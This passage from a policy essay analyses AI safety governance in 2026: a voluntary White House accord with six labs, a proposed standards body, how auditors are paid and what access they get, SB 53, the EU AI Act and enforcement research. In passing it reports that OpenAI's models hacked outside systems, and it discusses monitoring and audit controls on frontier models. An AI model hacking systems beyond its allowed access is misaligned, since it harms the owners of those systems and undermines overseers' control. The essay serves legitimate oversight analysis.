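*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them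 and oversee the fixes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support.

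The two executives who had most publicly dismissed calls for a joint slowdown led the effort to write a common safety commitment, and Amodei signed it. This is what a conduct norm without a doctrine should look like. But the accord adds little to what its signatories had already accepted in some form, and it does not require any of them to hold back a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord contains no penalties, creates no legal duties, and relies heavily on executives listening to their own staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can see a problem and still have no power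 over the people who decide what to do about it.

The government may still punish a lab informally. In October the administration's AI task force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Labs have reason to take such warnings seriously after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the administration punished the lab for keeping a limit on how customers used its models. As that dispute shows, penalties that officials impose at their discretion, without a rule or judge, can discourage careful behaviour as easily as careless behaviour.

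The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on one. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

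These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has not named an auditor by New Year's Day, its rivals and the press can ask why. But Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. The companies also did not promise to publish what the auditors find.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

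Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something stronger on 14 July, in an essay called *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted an American-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Industry would fund it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). He modelled it on FINRA, which brokers must join by law.

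*美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises a critique by three researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, who welcomed the proposed American body but found five gaps in it. Industry funding threatened its independence. Testing models for dangerous abilities would produce information of interest to spies, which FINRA has never had to handle. Other countries might not trust an American body. The body had no legal right of access to models and too few public experts to examine them, and the science of testing was immature. The researchers feared that unless these problems were solved, the body would become a certification department for the industry. They suggested separating the people who write standards from those who assess models, and making companies commit to providing money and access to their models.

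The White House considered a body run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. According to 李's account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

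Under the resulting plan, SAFA's four main functions would be to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Specifying practices could settle what the labs' vaguer promises require, so that each lab could tell whether the others had complied.

In late September, the working group had also not decided how membership would work or whether SAFA would test models itself or leave this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests some. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources. The group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or most open-weight developers, although later ones could include a developer whose model reached certain capability thresholds. Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement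 powers.

The group discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as scientific advisers. Some of the people discussed had not been approached. Barnes and Christiano both know the field well, but SAFA would set qualifications for the kind of work METR does, and its standards would apply to OpenAI. The field is so small that a body that excluded everyone with such ties might have trouble finding experts. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about the post of chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

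The labs had apparently not launched SAFA by early December. If they do, its most likely sanction is withholding or withdrawing approval, which will matter only if others act on it. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model had no police, but merchants consulted the judge's records before they traded. SAFA would similarly need customers, insurers or government buyers to check whether it had approved a lab's models before doing business with the lab. If the Pentagon or a large bank bought only approved models, a lab that lost its approval would lose sales.

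### Auditors and who pays them

The accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor. It does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could hire a demanding auditor and give it full access while another hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from such rules, but her criticism of the accord is correct.

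Accounting shows how such conflicts can go wrong. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect accounting firms. Karpf thinks embedded evaluators at AI labs would be more like Andersen than like bank supervisors, whose authority comes from the government. Evaluators paid far less than the engineers they work beside would be tempted to apply for jobs at the lab, and evaluators paid about as much as the engineers would probably depend on money from the lab or its investors.

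An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can help make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 of these factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close factories, whereas AI auditors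 in the United States report to no regulator with comparable power.

AI labs could copy the scheme without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund, letting SAFA or CAISI assign auditors, and agreeing not to dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) found that the labs' calls for outside checks left open who would choose the checkers.

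Access matters as much as money. A tester with only a customer's access can examine a finished model, but cannot see whether the lab used a more dangerous version internally or skipped a test during training. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see both, which could greatly shorten the time a lab profits from a secret breach. But Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges's objection that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A lab that withdrew access after a bad report would look guilty, which gives some protection, but only if outsiders knew about the report.

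Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the board and cannot stop a release; the company decides what to do. Auditors also have trouble keeping up, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. They can more easily check whether a lab ran the tests it promised than whether the model is safe. Checking that the tests were run is often enough to enforce a norm, provided the tests were worth running.

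### When a published promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases legal duties on the labs' own safety frameworks. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they have. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which partly addresses the problem that staff usually know of a breach long before a rival does.

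Suppose Alder promises in its framework to pause if its model completes a simulated network attack. The model does so, and Alder launches it anyway. Birch can only disapprove if all they share is a norm, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can sue. Alder cannot defend itself by arguing that the danger is exaggerated, because the law can enforce Alder's promise without deciding how dangerous AI is.

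But Alder can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 lets a company make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under that rule, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause just as it did. The law also gives labs a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. The maximum fine is $1 million, while a six-week delay might cost Anthropic up to about $2.8 billion in sales, on the earlier rough estimate. Even if a lab concerned only with profit were certain to be caught, the fine would not deter it, though the lawsuit itself might worry it more.

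SB 53 may not last in its present form. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. If Congress adopted it without a duty equivalent to SB 53's, American labs' safety frameworks would become mostly voluntary again.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. The Act's code of practice describes one way to comply, which includes a written safety framework, reports of serious incidents and, in many cases, independent outside testing. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both.

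Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost it far more. Europe supplies an observer, a judge and a substantial penalty on paper, but the powers are only four months old and there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

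American law already offers another route, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and accepted an order governing its conduct, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. An AI lab that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its models might face a similar case. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, who thinks it could be much more aggressive towards AI companies. Its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he is well placed to notice a false claim. A promise about future conduct is harder to treat as deception, because the company may have meant it at the time.

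### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit", such as a waiting period before a new model could help improve its successors, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

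The government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. This would give a public authority the power that auditors lack, and would cover Alder's worry about models that are dangerous before anyone sells them. Officials would also have to decide how much doubt about a model is acceptable, which is the question labs disagree on most.

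Karpf objected that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He is right that such rules would burden its rivals more. A limit on the industry's rate of progress could also protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect. But a power to block training could hurt Anthropic badly too.

A national law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and copying of American models. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at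 Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

### The argument over self-regulation

Trump, among the most powerful defenders of voluntary norms, told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to". They have a point about speed and breadth. The companies went from an idea to six signatures in about a week, while the plan for a body with federal oversight had stalled after two months. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had helped stop that plan, signed the accord.

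Voluntary norms can also change as knowledge improves. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, labs might have to keep running them long after they stopped being useful. If Anthropic finds that its 14-day waiting period is too short or pointless, it can change the period without an act of Congress. Competition for staff can also spread responsible practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Labs would lose this benefit if they did only what the law required.

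Yet Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public. His two positions are compatible, since competition for staff can improve the practices of labs that care about their reputation for safety but has little effect on labs that don't. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Cohen stresses the need for expertise that AI companies do not own, since a regulator who relies on the labs to explain their models can hardly contradict them.

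A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt about SAFA in The Information's report, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions mainly to answer public concern. The Forum, the accord and SAFA overlap considerably, so labs could point to a growing number of safety organisations without giving any of them power. The defenders' best reply is that INPO also began as an industry's answer to public alarm and became demanding. But INPO could report to an insurer and a federal regulator, and SAFA so far has the backing of neither.

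### Can enforcement weaken commitment?

People sometimes behave worse when a penalty replaces a sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

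In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found a similar effect in a setting closer to AI labs. Participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. They cooperated less when they faced weak inspections and small fines than when they faced none, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Stronger sanctions brought cooperation back up. SB 53's penalties look like the weak sanctions in this study. A lab's lawyers could treat $1 million as a minor expense, and its engineers might start asking whether a launch was legal instead of whether it was right.

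These studies involved parents and people playing a role, not companies with billions of dollars at stake. A company that was never strongly committed also has little commitment to lose. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) provides better evidence from real businesses, examining American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

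Inspection therefore seems to support voluntary commitments better than threats do, although the companies in this study all knew that a regulator with real powers backed the inspectors. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. For AI, this favours giving independent evaluators wide access to every lab, including those that behave well, and reserving large penalties for labs that deceive evaluators or refuse them access.
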